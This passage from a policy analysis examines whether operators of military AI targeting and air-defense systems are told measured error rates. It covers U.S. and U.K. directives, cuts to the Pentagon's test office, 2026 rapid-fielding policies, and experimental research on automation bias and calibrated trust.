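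The weapon's technologies and data sources must also be transparent to "relevant personnel", who must be able to audit and explain them. In an annotated copy of the directive, Scharre (2023) notes that this clause was new and connects it with the difficulty of explaining what deep learning systems do. The directive does not define "relevant", so a weapons program could try to satisfy the clause by explaining the software to engineers and auditors.

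The training rules come closest to requiring the armed services to tell operators a system's error rate. The services must train operators and commanders to understand a system's "functioning, capabilities, and limitations" in realistic conditions, including when an enemy interferes. A trainer could meet this rule by teaching the false alarm rate in each type of terrain and the number of trials behind it, but it would be hard to prove that a trainer broke the rule by saying only that performance may degrade in bad weather.

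Some autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The officials must confirm that operators and commanders have adequate training on the weapon's limitations. Supervised weapons that defend bases or ships against sudden or massed attacks are exempt, which would probably include Patriot's automatic mode. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review for urgent military need. Neither exception removes the general duties to test the weapon and train its operators.

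People who approve targets in software such as Maven may have less protection, because the directive covers only weapon systems. It clearly covers a weapon that points out possible targets to its own operator, but standalone software that nominates targets probably falls outside it. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that software which selects targets and decides when to strike them should itself count as a weapon system. That change would extend the training rules to more people but still not entitle them to be told an error rate.

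JSP 936, a Ministry of Defence publication of November 2024, sets the United Kingdom's standard as "appropriate human oversight". The Cove, an Australian Army website, compares this with the American requirement that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment". Wider British policy calls for "meaningful human control" through human involvement that suits the context. These phrases describe a person's part in the decision, but none specifies what the person must know about errors. A British officer who believed that false alarms almost never happened could watch every engagement and still oversee the weapon badly.

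### Where a test result can stop

An error rate has to pass through several organizations to reach a crew. The contractor builds the weapon and tests it first, a program office buys it for the government, operational testers try it with typical users, and trainers write the course. The software in the earlier example failed in 3 of 300 trials, and all 3 failures came in towns at dusk, where its failure rate was 6 percent. Suppose the contractor ran these trials with civilian vehicles, and in each failure the software labeled a vehicle a target. The table shows one way this invented result could shrink on its way to the crew.

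| Who receives it | What they receive | What they can no longer see |
|---|---|---|
| Contractor's engineers | Video of all 300 vehicles, with labels and scores | Nothing |
| Program office | "False alarm rate 1 percent. Requirement of 2 percent met." | The 6 percent rate in towns at dusk |
| Operational testers | "Requirement met." | The contractor's count |
| Trainers | "The software passed its tests." | Which errors the tests covered |
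| Crew | "Take care near civilian vehicles." | When to take more care than usual |

Nobody in this example has lied or broken a rule. The program office asks for a pass or a fail because it needs to know whether the contractor met the requirement. The pass itself is doubtful, because the 95 percent range for the error rate extends to 2.9 percent. If each of the four hand-offs had an 80 percent chance of preserving the useful figure, the figure would reach the crew 41 percent of the time.

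Sometimes operators aren't told an error rate because no one has measured it. If a contract sets a requirement for finding enemy vehicles but none for ignoring civilian ones, the contractor has little reason to pay for trials of how well the software ignores civilian vehicles. Weapons can also reach troops through the "middle tier of acquisition", a fast-track route that skips some of the usual steps. Military Times (2026) reported that in February 2026 the Pentagon's test office, DOT&E, was overseeing only 15 of about 110 such efforts. The services may test the others themselves, but DOT&E staff worried that the services could use the fast track to avoid tests the law would otherwise require.

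A company may treat the error rate as proprietary. Porter and colleagues reported that manufacturers have used trade secrecy to keep even government testers from seeing how their systems work. The program office's contract largely determines which data it receives. If the contract asks only for a summary of the results, the office may have to pay extra for the data from individual trials, which it needs to work out the error rate for towns at dusk.

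A crew can learn a classified error rate, since Patriot crews already handle secret codes for the radio challenge. But someone has to decide that the crew needs the figure, clear the right people and find a secure room to teach it in. A trainer whose course is unclassified has to leave it out.

A software update can make an error rate out of date before the crew sees the figure. The old figure may still be a reasonable guide, but only if someone compares the versions and tells the crew what changed.

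Finally, the trainers' organization may receive the result but not include it in the course, as may have happened with Patriot's misclassifications. Course hours are limited, and teaching operators about software errors leaves less time for lessons on moving, maintaining and firing the weapon.

### Cuts to the test office

Congress created DOT&E in 1983, after scandals over weapons such as the M16 rifle and the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun, to provide a check on testing that was independent of the weapons' developers. On May 27, 2025, Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth ordered it to stop all work that the law did not require. His order, *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), limited the office to 30 civilian and 15 military positions and ended its contractor support within a week. Hegseth wrote that an internal review had found redundant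 and non-essential functions that did not help the department deploy the best weapons quickly. He put the savings at more than $300 million a year.

The office had 126 authorized civilian positions at the time, 106 of them filled, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). It later regained some of the positions it had lost, and figures from GAO add up to 45 authorized positions in January 2026. The teams for air, naval and land warfare, which oversee many of the weapons discussed here, together had 48 positions before the order, 14 just after it and 19 in January.

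GAO reported in a June 30, 2026 audit of the cuts that the test office's oversight list had shrunk from 265 programs in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in fiscal year 2025. Not all of the drop was due to the loss of staff, since some programs had finished testing, others had merged or ended, and the office had judged that some no longer needed oversight. Even with the shorter list, the number of programs per authorized civilian position rose from about two to nearly four.

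The office's action officers, who assess individual weapons, told GAO that they now had more programs, programs outside their expertise, or both. They described a shortage of knowledge about electronic warfare, such as jamming, which can greatly change a weapon's error rate. They also said the cuts had increased the risk of troops receiving weapons with "undocumented operational shortfalls". Military Times noted that this is a risk, not a confirmed case. The action officers had an obvious interest in defending their office, but they were also best placed to know what it no longer checked.

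An undocumented fault is worse for a crew than a classified one. A commander can later decide that crews need to know about a fault that testers recorded and classified, but a fault nobody looked for may go unrecorded until it causes an accident.

The cuts also made existing results harder to use. The Institute for Defense Analyses manages the Pentagon's raw test data under contract, and when its support ended, action officers lost access to the data for about two months. They also lost some of the secure rooms where they could work on classified programs. By May 2026 the office had missed a deadline to report to Congress on how the reorganization had affected testing.

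### Public reports and operators' information

DOT&E's unclassified annual reports had disappeared from its website by July 31, 2026. Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross demanded their return in a letter that the U.S. Senate (2026) published in August. They accepted that some findings must be classified, but wrote that the law also requires the office to give Congress an unclassified version. They said the department's justification for withholding already unclassified reports was unclear. Terrill (2026) covered the dispute in *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*.

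Removing these reports did not necessarily deprive crews of anything, because a military could keep every figure secret from the public and still teach them all to its operators through its own channels. The recent public entry on Aegis, for example, described performance problems in terms too general for a watchstander to act on. Publishing more would not necessarily help crews either, because an error rate in a long public report is of little use to someone who never studies it.

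The public reports matter to operators mainly because members of Congress, journalists and allied forces can read about a recurring fault and press the department to correct it or explain what it has told crews. Trainers can also use an unclassified report without special arrangements. If the reports stay offline, outsiders will find it harder to check whether crews are learning about known faults, but the absence of reports is not evidence that crews are uninformed.

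### Faster fielding in 2026

The Department of War (2026), as the Department of Defense now also calls itself, issued an AI strategy on January 9 that lists test and evaluation among the "blockers" to rapid fielding. The strategy set up a monthly Barrier Removal Board that can waive requirements not set by statute. Directive 3000.09 is department policy, so the board could probably waive some of its testing and training rules. It is not publicly known whether it has. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* describes a Senate bill that would put some of the directive's testing rules into law, so the board could no longer waive them.

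Hegseth defends these changes by arguing that military AI is a race in which moving too slowly is more dangerous than accepting imperfect systems. Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* quotes him as saying that the department now treats barriers in testing and other areas as "operational risks". The argument has some merit, because a base that faces drone attacks every night may well be safer with an interceptor that has had 40 trials than with no interceptor while testers complete 300. But it is an argument for fewer tests before fielding, not for keeping the results from the crew. The department could deliver the interceptor early and tell its operators that it has had 40 trials, none of them in rain.

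The strategy also calls for suppliers' latest AI models to be in use within 30 days of public release. This applies most clearly to language models and other commercial products, such as the one in Maven, and it leaves little time to measure errors in military tasks. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, agree that many of the old barriers were overdue for removal, but argue that the department has not built enough capacity to evaluate what it now buys so quickly. The strategy does call for user feedback "within days not years", which could reveal errors faster than formal tests. Calculating an error rate from that feedback would require someone to record both the wrong outputs and the total number of outputs.

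The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on June 5, defines reliability as performing "as required, without failure, under given conditions", which rightly ties reliability to conditions of use. It gave officials 120 days, until October 3, to create an AI curriculum that would cover the technology's limitations and to submit standard methods for testing it. These could help a great deal if the methods produce error rates by condition and the curriculum teaches people to use those rates, but the memorandum requires neither.

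Kane and Chaudhry criticize the memorandum because it doesn't name an office to make sure that AI systems are reliable or fund that work. Their criticism is largely fair, although the memorandum did make the Secretary of War (acting through the director of the National Security Agency) and the Director of National Intelligence responsible for the test methods.

The memorandum also ordered an update of Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, by September 3, and annual reviews after that. It is unclear whether the department has issued the update, so some of the 2023 rules may have changed. A week after the memorandum, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked Hegseth how the department would protect troops and allies if a revision shortened testing or limited the judgment of commanders and operators. A revision could just as easily help operators by closing the gap in the current text with one added sentence,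 requiring trainers to give them measured error rates, the conditions under which those rates were measured, and the number of trials.

On September 30, Hegseth also announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring the military's scattered drone programs together. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the command is due to reach an initial capability by October 1, 2027. A full command needs legislation, though officials wrote that Hegseth could delegate existing powers if Congress did not act. The command's stated mission is to work with industry to build and sustain cheap uncrewed systems quickly and in large numbers, and the published wording does not mention testing. But the plan also directs the services to create career fields for robotics. Specialist operators would have more time to learn where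 their systems fail than soldiers who operate drones as an extra duty.

### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

Suppliers may know about weaknesses that the military has not yet measured. In early 2026 Anthropic clashed with the Pentagon over limits on military use of its Claude models. Among other things, the company objected to fully autonomous weapons, for which it considered current models too unreliable. Kane and Chaudhry report that on May 1, after the dispute, the Pentagon increased the number of suppliers of advanced AI on its most highly classified networks from one to eight.

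Anthropic's objection was a public warning about reliability from a company that knew its product well, but operators could not have used it as an error rate. "Too unreliable" does not specify how often the model would be wrong, whether the errors would be false alarms or misses, or in which tasks they would occur. Anthropic could test Claude in its own labs, but it would have needed the military's data to measure errors in real targeting. The scope of the objection was also uncertain. Tan notes that the directive's definitions were part of the dispute, and the directive counts a weapon as autonomous even when an operator can override it. Someone who thinks "fully autonomous" means that no person is watching would apply Anthropic's limit to far fewer weapons.

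The department held that companies should not restrict lawful military uses. Its January strategy had already called for contracts that permit "any lawful use", and the June memorandum added that no company should be able to disable or degrade an AI system on which American forces depend. These demands are understandable, because a commander can't base plans on a system that a supplier might withdraw in the middle of a war. But they concern who decides how to use the model. A contract could leave that decision entirely to the government and still require the supplier to hand over its test results, known weaknesses and changes in each version.

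The dispute may have made suppliers more cautious about stating limits in public, although the sources describe a conflict over enforcing those limits. There are also eight suppliers. If software can switch between their models, an error rate for one model does not apply to another, and an analyst may not know which model wrote the summary on the screen.

### Reasons to withhold error rates

Enemies could exploit some error rates. If a recognizer misses 60 percent of vehicles with a certain camouflage pattern, an enemy who learns this will paint more vehicles with it. Error rates are also harder to keep secret when more people know them. If each person had a 1 in 1,000 chance of revealing the figure in a year, independently of the others, the chance of a leak that year would be about 1 percent with 10 people and 63 percent with 1,000. This is a serious problem for cheap drones with thousands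 of operators, any of whom the enemy might capture.

The argument is weaker for other kinds of information. An enemy would learn very little about how to avoid attack from an average false alarm rate for civilian vehicles. Some weaknesses also stop being useful to an enemy once crews know about them. If Patriot crews at Dhahran had known to restart their systems well before 20 hours of operation, an Iraqi officer who learned about the clock fault could have done little with it. The details most worth protecting are about weaknesses that an enemy can exploit and a crew can't correct. Even then, the crew can receive an instruction, such as "do not rely on automatic search in this sector", without the reason for it.

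Another objection is that a single number misleads. Kane and Chaudhry cite a benchmark on which advanced language models gave invented answers to roughly 27 to 85 percent of short factual questions. An analyst could do little with that range because it covers different models, most of the questions have nothing to do with targeting, and the benchmark dates from 2025, so newer models have replaced the ones it tested. But if crews have no figure, they will form their own estimate from whatever they have seen. Patriot crews in 2003 had seen smooth drills, and their estimate was close to zero. A rate reported with its conditions and number of trials could still mislead some people, but it would have given them a better starting point.

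Some commanders may fear that crews will stop using a good system if they hear about its errors. A missile defense crew that hesitates because 1 label in 100 is wrong could allow a disaster. But crews can also abandon a system whose errors nobody has explained to them. Kane and Chaudhry warn that rushed evaluation leaves it unclear where a model fails, and that operators learn to distrust and bypass such a model. Analysts in Somalia abandoned Maven's early algorithms after watching the boxes flicker, without needing to be told an error rate. Experiments on how people behave can help show which effect is larger.

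It may also make more sense to give the figures to the commander. The Tornado crew had less than ten seconds, too little time to weigh a probability. A commander can use the rate hours earlier to choose between automatic and semi-automatic mode, or to keep a weapon out of a town. Commanders also see enough cases for a rate to be useful. American forces carried out 13,000 strikes in 38 days in the 2026 Iran campaign, according to Kane and Chaudhry. If 1 percent of strikes in a campaign of that size hit the wrong object, about 130 would be errors. An operator who took part in 20 strikes would have an 82 percent chance of seeing no errors, and could easily conclude that the software never makes mistakes.

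This argument is good for a fast air defense weapon, provided the commander turns the figure into orders that the crew understands. The launcher standby procedure of 2003 was an attempt to do that, and it failed partly because "ready" had come to mean "fire" without everyone realizing it. The argument is much weaker for software that nominates targets. The person approving a target may have minutes or hours and is there to catch the software's errors, so a commander who withholds the error rate makes that check less useful.

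## How people respond when told a system's reliability

Telling operators how often a system errs is worthwhile only if it helps them make better decisions. Psychologists have tested whether it does, mostly in experiments with volunteers at computers. People who are told how reliable an aid is generally adjust their use of it more sensibly than people who have to work that out themselves. But some experiments found little benefit, and in others the information led people to trust a poor aid.

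Operators can rely on a system too much or too little. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) divides automation bias into errors of omission, where a person fails to act because the automation raised no alert, and errors of commission, where a person follows its wrong advice. The Patriot crews of 2003, who trusted wrong labels, made errors of commission. Researchers use the term algorithm aversion for the opposite error, rejecting good advice from software. In 1988 the crew of the cruiser USS Vincennes disregarded correct information from the ship's Aegis system and shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people aboard. If an error rate only made every operator warier of the software, it might prevent accidents like Patriot's but cause more like the Vincennes shootdown.

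Most of the experiments therefore aim at what Lee and See, in *Trust in automation*, call appropriate reliance. They argue that trust guides people's reliance on automation when its complexity or an unexpected situation keeps them from fully understanding it. An operator working with a machine-learned recognizer is nearly always in that position.

### Good reliance and mere agreement

Researchers often measure reliance by counting how often people agree with an aid. Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, point out that studies have used this count to measure both calibrated trust and appropriate reliance. The count is a poor measure of either, because people can agree with an aid when it is wrong.

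Williams (2026), in *From Process to Evidence*, an article about lawyers' use of AI, gives a better test, which measures both how often people accept correct output and how often they catch incorrect output. Suppose a recognizer labels 100 vehicles as military or civilian and gets 80 right, and three operators each accept or reverse its labels.

| | Accepts every label | Accepts 80 labels at random | Checks each label well |
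|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Correct labels accepted, of 80 | 80 | 64 | 76 |
| Wrong labels caught, of 20 | 0 | 4 | 16 |
| Labels accepted in total | 100 | 80 | 80 |
| Right final decisions | 80 | 68 | 92 |

Two operators each agree with the recognizer 80 percent of the time, which matches its accuracy. The one who accepts labels at random makes 68 right decisions out of 100, while the one who checks them well makes 92. An operator who accepted every label without checking would make 80, more than the one who accepts them at random.

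Williams considers the share of wrong outputs caught to be the more critical rate, and warns that reviewers can't find some errors by looking at the output. If a legal draft leaves out an important precedent, the lawyer can discover the gap only by redoing the research. An operator has the same difficulty when the software misses a vehicle, because there is no box on the screen to check.

The kind of error also affects people's behavior. Joachim Meyer, who studies warning systems, distinguishes compliance, or acting when the system gives an alert, from reliance in the narrow sense of taking no precautions when it is silent. Frequent false alarms mainly reduce compliance, and frequent misses mainly reduce reliance in this sense.

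### Simulated combat identification

The experiments that most closely resembled a decision to fire came from a Canadian defence project that ended in 2009. *Combat Identification (15au)* (Bryant, 2009) summarizes them. They concerned an aid for infantry in which a laser on the soldier's rifle sends a coded query and a device on a friendly soldier's helmet replies. The aid can't identify anyone without a working helmet device, so a target that doesn't reply could be an enemy, a civilian or a friend with broken equipment. The soldier has to decide how much to infer from the lack of a reply. The watch on USS Gettysburg had a similar problem with aircraft that did not answer.

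In *Trust and Reliance on an Automated Combat Identification System*, Wang, Jamieson and Hollands (2009) had 24 volunteers decide whether to shoot targets in a simulation, sometimes unaided and sometimes with an aid whose reliability varied. They told half the volunteers how reliable the aid was and left the other half to judge it from experience.

Earlier researchers had not defined reliance clearly, so the team built a measure from signal detection theory, a standard way of analyzing decisions made on uncertain evidence. The theory separates sensitivity, which is how well a person tells enemies from friends, from response bias, which is how ready the person is to shoot. Response bias can be expressed as a threshold, β. The person shoots when an enemy would be more than β times as likely as a friend to produce what they see. If enemies and friends are equally common and the two mistakes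 are equally bad, the best value of β is 1.

An aid should change this threshold. Suppose four out of five targets that do not reply are enemies. The odds that a silent target is an enemy are then 4 to 1, so the best threshold falls to 1/4, and a person needs much less visual evidence before shooting. If only two out of three silent targets are enemies, the odds are 2 to 1 and the best threshold is 1/2. The researchers can estimate a volunteer's actual threshold from the share of enemies and the share of friends that the volunteer shot. A volunteer whose threshold is still 1 in either case is relying on the aid too little, and one whose threshold is 1/10 when it should be 1/2 is relying on it too much.

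Participants who knew the aid's reliability adjusted their thresholds more appropriately than those who did not. Bryant reports that participants had difficulty estimating the reliability themselves. Those who believed the aid was reliable tended to trust it, and those who trusted it tended to rely on it. But belief in its reliability did not correlate strongly with reliance, so a person could apparently believe an aid was reliable and still not rely on it much.

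This is the best direct evidence that disclosure helps, but each group had 12 people. The reliability figure was also accurate in the simulation, whereas a figure from a test range may be wrong in combat. A volunteer can move the threshold in the right direction without getting better at telling which silent targets are friends. The result therefore supports disclosing an error rate to help people set their general level of caution, more than to help them judge a particular target.

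The same team also varied how the aid was switched on and how it gave its answer, because the simulated aids differed from real prototypes. These details generally did not affect how much people relied on the aid, but they did affect how much people said they trusted it. A finding about trust in one simulated device may therefore not hold for the device soldiers receive.

In a further experiment, Neyedli, Hollands and Jamieson, who published a fuller account in 2011, displayed the aid's reliability on the screen. They compared a graphic that dimmed and broke up as reliability fell with one that showed reliability as a proportion. They also tested putting this information in the identification symbol against showing it separately. According to Bryant, the degrading graphic increased sensitivity, and people relied on the aid more appropriately when reliability and identity appeared together.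 This goes further than the result from Wang and colleagues, because higher sensitivity means people got better at telling enemies from friends.

Few experiments of this kind have used soldiers. *The Effects of Degraded Vision and Automatic Combat Identification Reliability on Infantry* describes live-fire scenarios with 12 military police soldiers. They fired M16 rifles fitted with an identification aid that was right either 100 or 60 percent of the time, and wore goggles that let through different amounts of light. Both the goggles and the aid's reliability had statistically significant effects. Using real weapons under time pressure is a strength of the experiment, but it did not compare soldiers who knew the aid's reliability with soldiers who did not.

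Operators will also receive an error rate alongside other information that affects their decisions. In another experiment that Bryant describes, 28 Canadian reservists patrolled a simulated village and decided whether each soldier they met was friendly, neutral or hostile. Before some groups of encounters, they read a briefing about a general threat. They then reported more hostile contacts but were not significantly better at recognizing real ones. They also called somewhat more friends and neutrals hostile, although this difference was only marginally significant. A crew told in one briefing that "the software mislabels 1 friend in 100" and to "expect an attack tonight" may act mainly on the warning of an attack.

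### Explanations and updated confidence

An operator who sees the software make an obvious mistake may stop using it altogether. *The Role of Trust in Automation Reliance* (Dzindolet and colleagues, 2003) reports three studies in which university students looked at slides of terrain at Fort Sill, an Army post in Oklahoma, and judged whether a camouflaged soldier was present, with an automated aid giving its opinion. The students first considered the aid trustworthy. After they saw it make errors, they distrusted even a reliable aid, unless the researchers explained why it might err.

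The explanation also raised trust and reliance when they were unwarranted. This is a problem for proposals to replace error rates with descriptions of how a system fails. Telling operators that "the software can mistake a tractor for a tank at dusk" may make them more forgiving of all its mistakes, including unrelated ones. An explanation should come with a rate so that operators can judge whether the mistakes it describes are rare or common.

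The students' initial faith in the aid may have caused part of the problem. In earlier experiments with nearly 275 students, published in 2002, Dzindolet and colleagues found that people tended to rely on themselves. The students were quicker to ignore automated aids than human ones, even though they said they preferred the automated ones. The researchers suggested that people expect automation to be nearly perfect, so a machine's error damages trust more than the same error by a person. If this is right, telling operators at the start that the software will make mistakes could protect their trust in it and make them more careful.

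McGuirl and Sarter (2006) examined a more basic limitation of overall rates in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids by Presenting Dynamic System Confidence Information*. Thirty instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches in a moving flight simulator, using a neural network that helped them detect and deal with ice on the aircraft. The researchers told 15 pilots only the aid's overall reliability and gave the other 15 continually updated information about the aid's confidence.

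Pilots who were shown the aid's updated confidence had significantly fewer stalls due to icing. They were more likely to reverse their first response when it did not work, and they estimated the aid's accuracy better. The control group had an overall reliability figure, so the experiment shows that information about the present case can help even when people already know the average. The experiment is also valuable because it used trained professionals and measured stalls instead of asking people how they felt about the aid.

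The benefit depends on how well the displayed confidence matches the aid's accuracy. An aid as overconfident as the Air Force's experimental recognition program would have misled pilots with every update. An enemy can also design a decoy to produce a high score, a problem the icing aid did not face. For a weapon, this experiment supports displaying confidence scores only if someone has checked that they match accuracy in conditions similar to those where the weapon will be used.

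People may also consider who or what is expressing confidence. In *The Effects of Automation Expertise and System Confidence on Trust Behaviors*, Spain and Bliss (2009) had 41 participants look for targets with advice from an imperfect aid. They presented the aid as an expert or a novice, and its confidence as 75, 50 or 25 percent. Participants were more willing to comply when an expert aid was highly confident. That is sensible if expertise and confidence predict accuracy, but willingness to comply again measures agreement, not how many wrong answers people caught.

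### Figures that are wrong or that people misuse

Operators may receive a reliability figure that is out of date or inflated by the manufacturer. Barg-Walkow and Rogers (2016), in *The Effect of Incorrect Reliability Information on Expectations, Perceptions, and Use of Automation*, studied the effect of wrong figures using an aid that was right 75 percent of the time. They told some participants the true figure, others 90 percent and others 60 percent. Participants then used the aid while doing another task, over two days in one experiment and four in the other.

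All participants at first expected the aid to be as reliable as the researchers had told them. Those told 90 percent corrected their estimates after the first day, while those told 60 percent kept underestimating the aid until the end. The groups differed little in how much they used the aid, so the false figures affected their estimates more than their behavior.

This seems to conflict with the results of Wang and colleagues, whose volunteers did behave differently when they knew the aid's reliability. One likely reason is that the reliability varied during the experiment, so volunteers could not easily have learned it in time on their own. Barg-Walkow and Rogers kept their aid's reliability constant for days, long enough for people to learn it from experience. If so, a stated rate is most useful just after the conditions or the software have changed, when testers are least likely to have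 a current one.

People can also believe a correct figure and use it badly. In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour in Response to Alarms of Varying Reliability* (Bliss, Gilson and Deaton, 1995), about 90 percent of participants matched the share of alarms they answered to the share that were genuine. If 75 percent of the alarms were genuine, they answered about 75 percent of all alarms. About 10 percent took an all-or-nothing approach.

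If people can't tell which alarms are genuine, matching leads to more mistakes than a simple rule would, even though it looks like calibrated trust because agreement rises and falls with the system's reliability. Let p be the share of alarms that are genuine. Someone who answers every alarm is right with probability p. Someone who matches answers a random share p of the alarms and is right with probability p × p + (1 − p) × (1 − p), where the first term covers genuine alarms answered and the second covers false alarms ignored. For p = 0.75, the total is 0.5625 + 0.0625, or 62.5 percent, compared with 75 percent for answering every alarm. The operator in the earlier table who accepted 80 labels at random was matching.

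Answering every alarm isn't always right either, because a false alarm that leads to a missile launch does far more harm than one that leads to a wasted glance. The arithmetic shows that varying one's response at random is a bad way to use a reliability figure. An operator who knows that 1 label in 4 is wrong should doubt the labels most likely to be wrong, such as those from a dirty lens or an unfamiliar angle. If the operator has no evidence about which labels those are, they need another sensor, more time or a fixed rule from the commander.

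One attempt to change how much real drone operators trusted a system largely failed. Wilson, Long and colleagues (2022) recruited 22 US Army operators of Gray Eagle and Shadow drones for *Designing a Trust Manipulation for Unmanned Aerial Systems*. Each flew a one-hour mission in an Army simulator, looking for an important person in a crowded civilian area. A target identification system also alerted them to possible enemy armored personnel carriers, and they had to confirm or deny that each was there. The system was 90 percent accurate for half the operators, with 10 percent false alarms, and 70 percent accurate for the other half, with 30 percent false alarms.

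The researchers varied what the operators experienced, so the study did not test disclosure. Two standard questionnaires showed no difference in trust, although the researchers had expected a large one. On single questions, however, operators with the more accurate system rated it as more consistent and said they were more inclined to believe it over themselves when uncertain. The published results do not include how often operators acted on the alerts.

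The experiment was too small to settle much, because the pandemic limited recruitment to 22 people instead of the planned 34. With 11 in each group, a standard two-sided test has only about a 60 percent chance of detecting a difference as large as the researchers expected, and about a 20 percent chance of detecting one half that size. Still, if an hour with a system that is wrong three times as often barely changes professional operators' overall trust, operators may be slow to learn an error rate from experience on the job, which is an argument for telling them what it is.

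### Who relies too much

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2024) reports the largest experiment on automation bias in military decisions. In 2022, Horowitz and Kahn surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries: the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Sweden, Australia, Japan, South Korea, China and Russia (only city residents in the last two). Participants decided whether aircraft in pictures belonged to their own country or an enemy, using the taper of the wings and the shapes of the wing tips and tail.

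After five practice rounds with feedback, each participant judged ten partly hidden aircraft, with 7 or 10 seconds for each. In most rounds, they then received a recommendation from either an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers described this adviser either as having "undergone extensive testing and training" for such conditions or as still in testing.

Horowitz and Kahn found that people with the least background in AI were slightly averse to it. Those with a little more were the most prone to automation bias, which leveled off among people with the strongest backgrounds. They compared this with the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their competence. If the pattern holds for operators, a one-hour introduction to a weapon's software could make reliance worse than no introduction. But the measure of AI knowledge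 was weak, consisting of two quiz questions that only 25 of the 9,000 participants answered correctly.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment*, gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, in May 2025 and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were aged 25 or under and had attended university. The cadets switched to a wrong answer on an AI's advice in 3.9 percent of trials (20 of 516), and the comparison group did so in 9.0 percent (143 of 1,592). These were easier rounds, in which participants could check the features for themselves.

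When the AI's advice was wrong, cadets had an estimated 8.3 percent chance of following it, compared with 18.2 percent for the public. These estimates come from a statistical model and are adjusted for age, sex, background in AI, attitudes to AI and accuracy in the practice rounds. The researchers suggest that military education, including education about AI, makes cadets better calibrated, though they say they can't prove it.

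Another explanation is that the cadets were better at recognizing the aircraft. In practice rounds they were right 77 percent of the time, compared with 52 percent for the public, which is barely better than chance. Someone who is guessing has good reason to take advice. Including practice accuracy in the model should reduce this problem, but five rounds give only a rough measure of skill. The groups also differed in nationality and in the year they were surveyed, and the cadets received a little course credit for taking part.

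The cadets appeared no better than the public at accepting good advice. Kahn and colleagues report that cadets refused correct advice in 44.4 percent of trials and the public in 45.1 percent, which would make algorithm aversion far more common than automation bias. These figures probably exaggerate the aversion, because participants counted as following the AI only if they switched to its answer. The 236 cadets each played five easier rounds, and four of the nine experimental conditions included AI advice, so about 524 trials should have had it. That is close to the 516 in the comparison, which therefore seems to include trials in which the AI agreed with a participant's first answer. A cadet who was right from the start and didn't switch would then count as refusing good advice. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't fully distinguish distrust of the AI from confidence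 in one's own answer.

The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested as when it was described as still in testing. Whether the adviser was an AI or a human made little difference. The young people in the public sample hardly responded to the description, although the full nine-country sample did. The cadets' response is encouraging for anyone who wants to give officers information about testing.

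But the researchers decided at random whether each recommendation was correct, so advice from a system with "extensive testing" was no better. The cadets' response was reasonable, since tested systems are usually better, but it did not help them in the experiment. A manufacturer could exploit this response, because a reassuring phrase with no figures to support it can nearly double how often future officers defer.

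### A criticism of calibrated trust as a goal

Benk and Sokol question whether researchers should aim for calibrated trust. They accept that it suits well-defined problems, in which people know the possible states and outcomes, but argue that researchers now apply it to problems that aren't well defined. In their example, a hiker in fog with a storm approaching asks an AI which path to take. The AI correctly recommends the shorter path, which has no shelter, and the hiker slips in the rain and injures their head. The hiker was right to trust the AI about the distance but needed to ask whether to take the shorter path, wait or turn back.

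The objection to calibrated trust has three parts. It requires someone to know the right answer, so that people can compare their trust with the system's actual performance. It also requires a stable standard of performance, but advice from AI may change what users believe or want. Finally, it assumes the user's options are already set, when deciding what they are may be the harder task.

The criticism applies only weakly to a label like "anti-radiation missile", because investigators can usually find out afterwards whether the object was one. For such labels, the share of correct outputs that people accept and the share of wrong ones they catch remain the best measures available. Benk and Sokol themselves concede that it is difficult to judge decisions by their process instead of their outcome.

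The limits of error rates matter much more for target-nominating software. Lavender's error rate depended on how the army defined a militant. If officers gradually adopted the software's output as their definition of a militant, they would agree with it more often even if it became no more accurate. There may also be no correct ranking of targets to measure errors against. And an officer who is asked only to approve or reject a target may never consider waiting for another drone pass, and knowing the error rate wouldn't raise that option.

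### From the laboratory to combat

Some findings probably carry over to combat. People have trouble estimating reliability from experience, and this should be harder in combat, where they often never learn whether a label was right. Information about the present case should also still be more useful than an average, because this follows from the logic of the decision as well as from the experiment with pilots. The time limits are realistic too, since participants in the aircraft experiments had 7 or 10 seconds and the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had less than 10.

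The size of the effects is much less likely to carry over, partly because the aids in these experiments made so many errors. With an aid that is right 75 percent of the time, a participant has a 99.7 percent chance of seeing at least one error in 20 outputs, which helps explain why people who had heard "90 percent" soon corrected their estimates. But if a trainer says a weapon's labels are right 99.9 percent of the time when the true figure is 99 percent, 37 percent of operators will have seen no error after 100 labels, even if they learn the truth about every label, so the exaggeration could go unnoticed for months.

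Rare errors are also harder to catch. A review by Lyell and Coiera (2016), cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that people made more automation bias errors with consistently accurate aids than with aids whose accuracy varied. As a weapon's software improves, a laboratory result obtained with a 70 percent accurate aid becomes less useful for predicting how the people supervising the weapon will behave.

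Volunteers in an experiment know they will soon have to make a decision, while a missile crew may watch a screen for weeks before making one. Knowing a system's limits may not be enough to keep people alert for that long. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita recount that Jon McNeill, then Tesla's president, tested the company's Autopilot driving system in 2016 and wrote that he had missed highway exits while absorbed in emails and calls. He acknowledged that this was not a recommended use.

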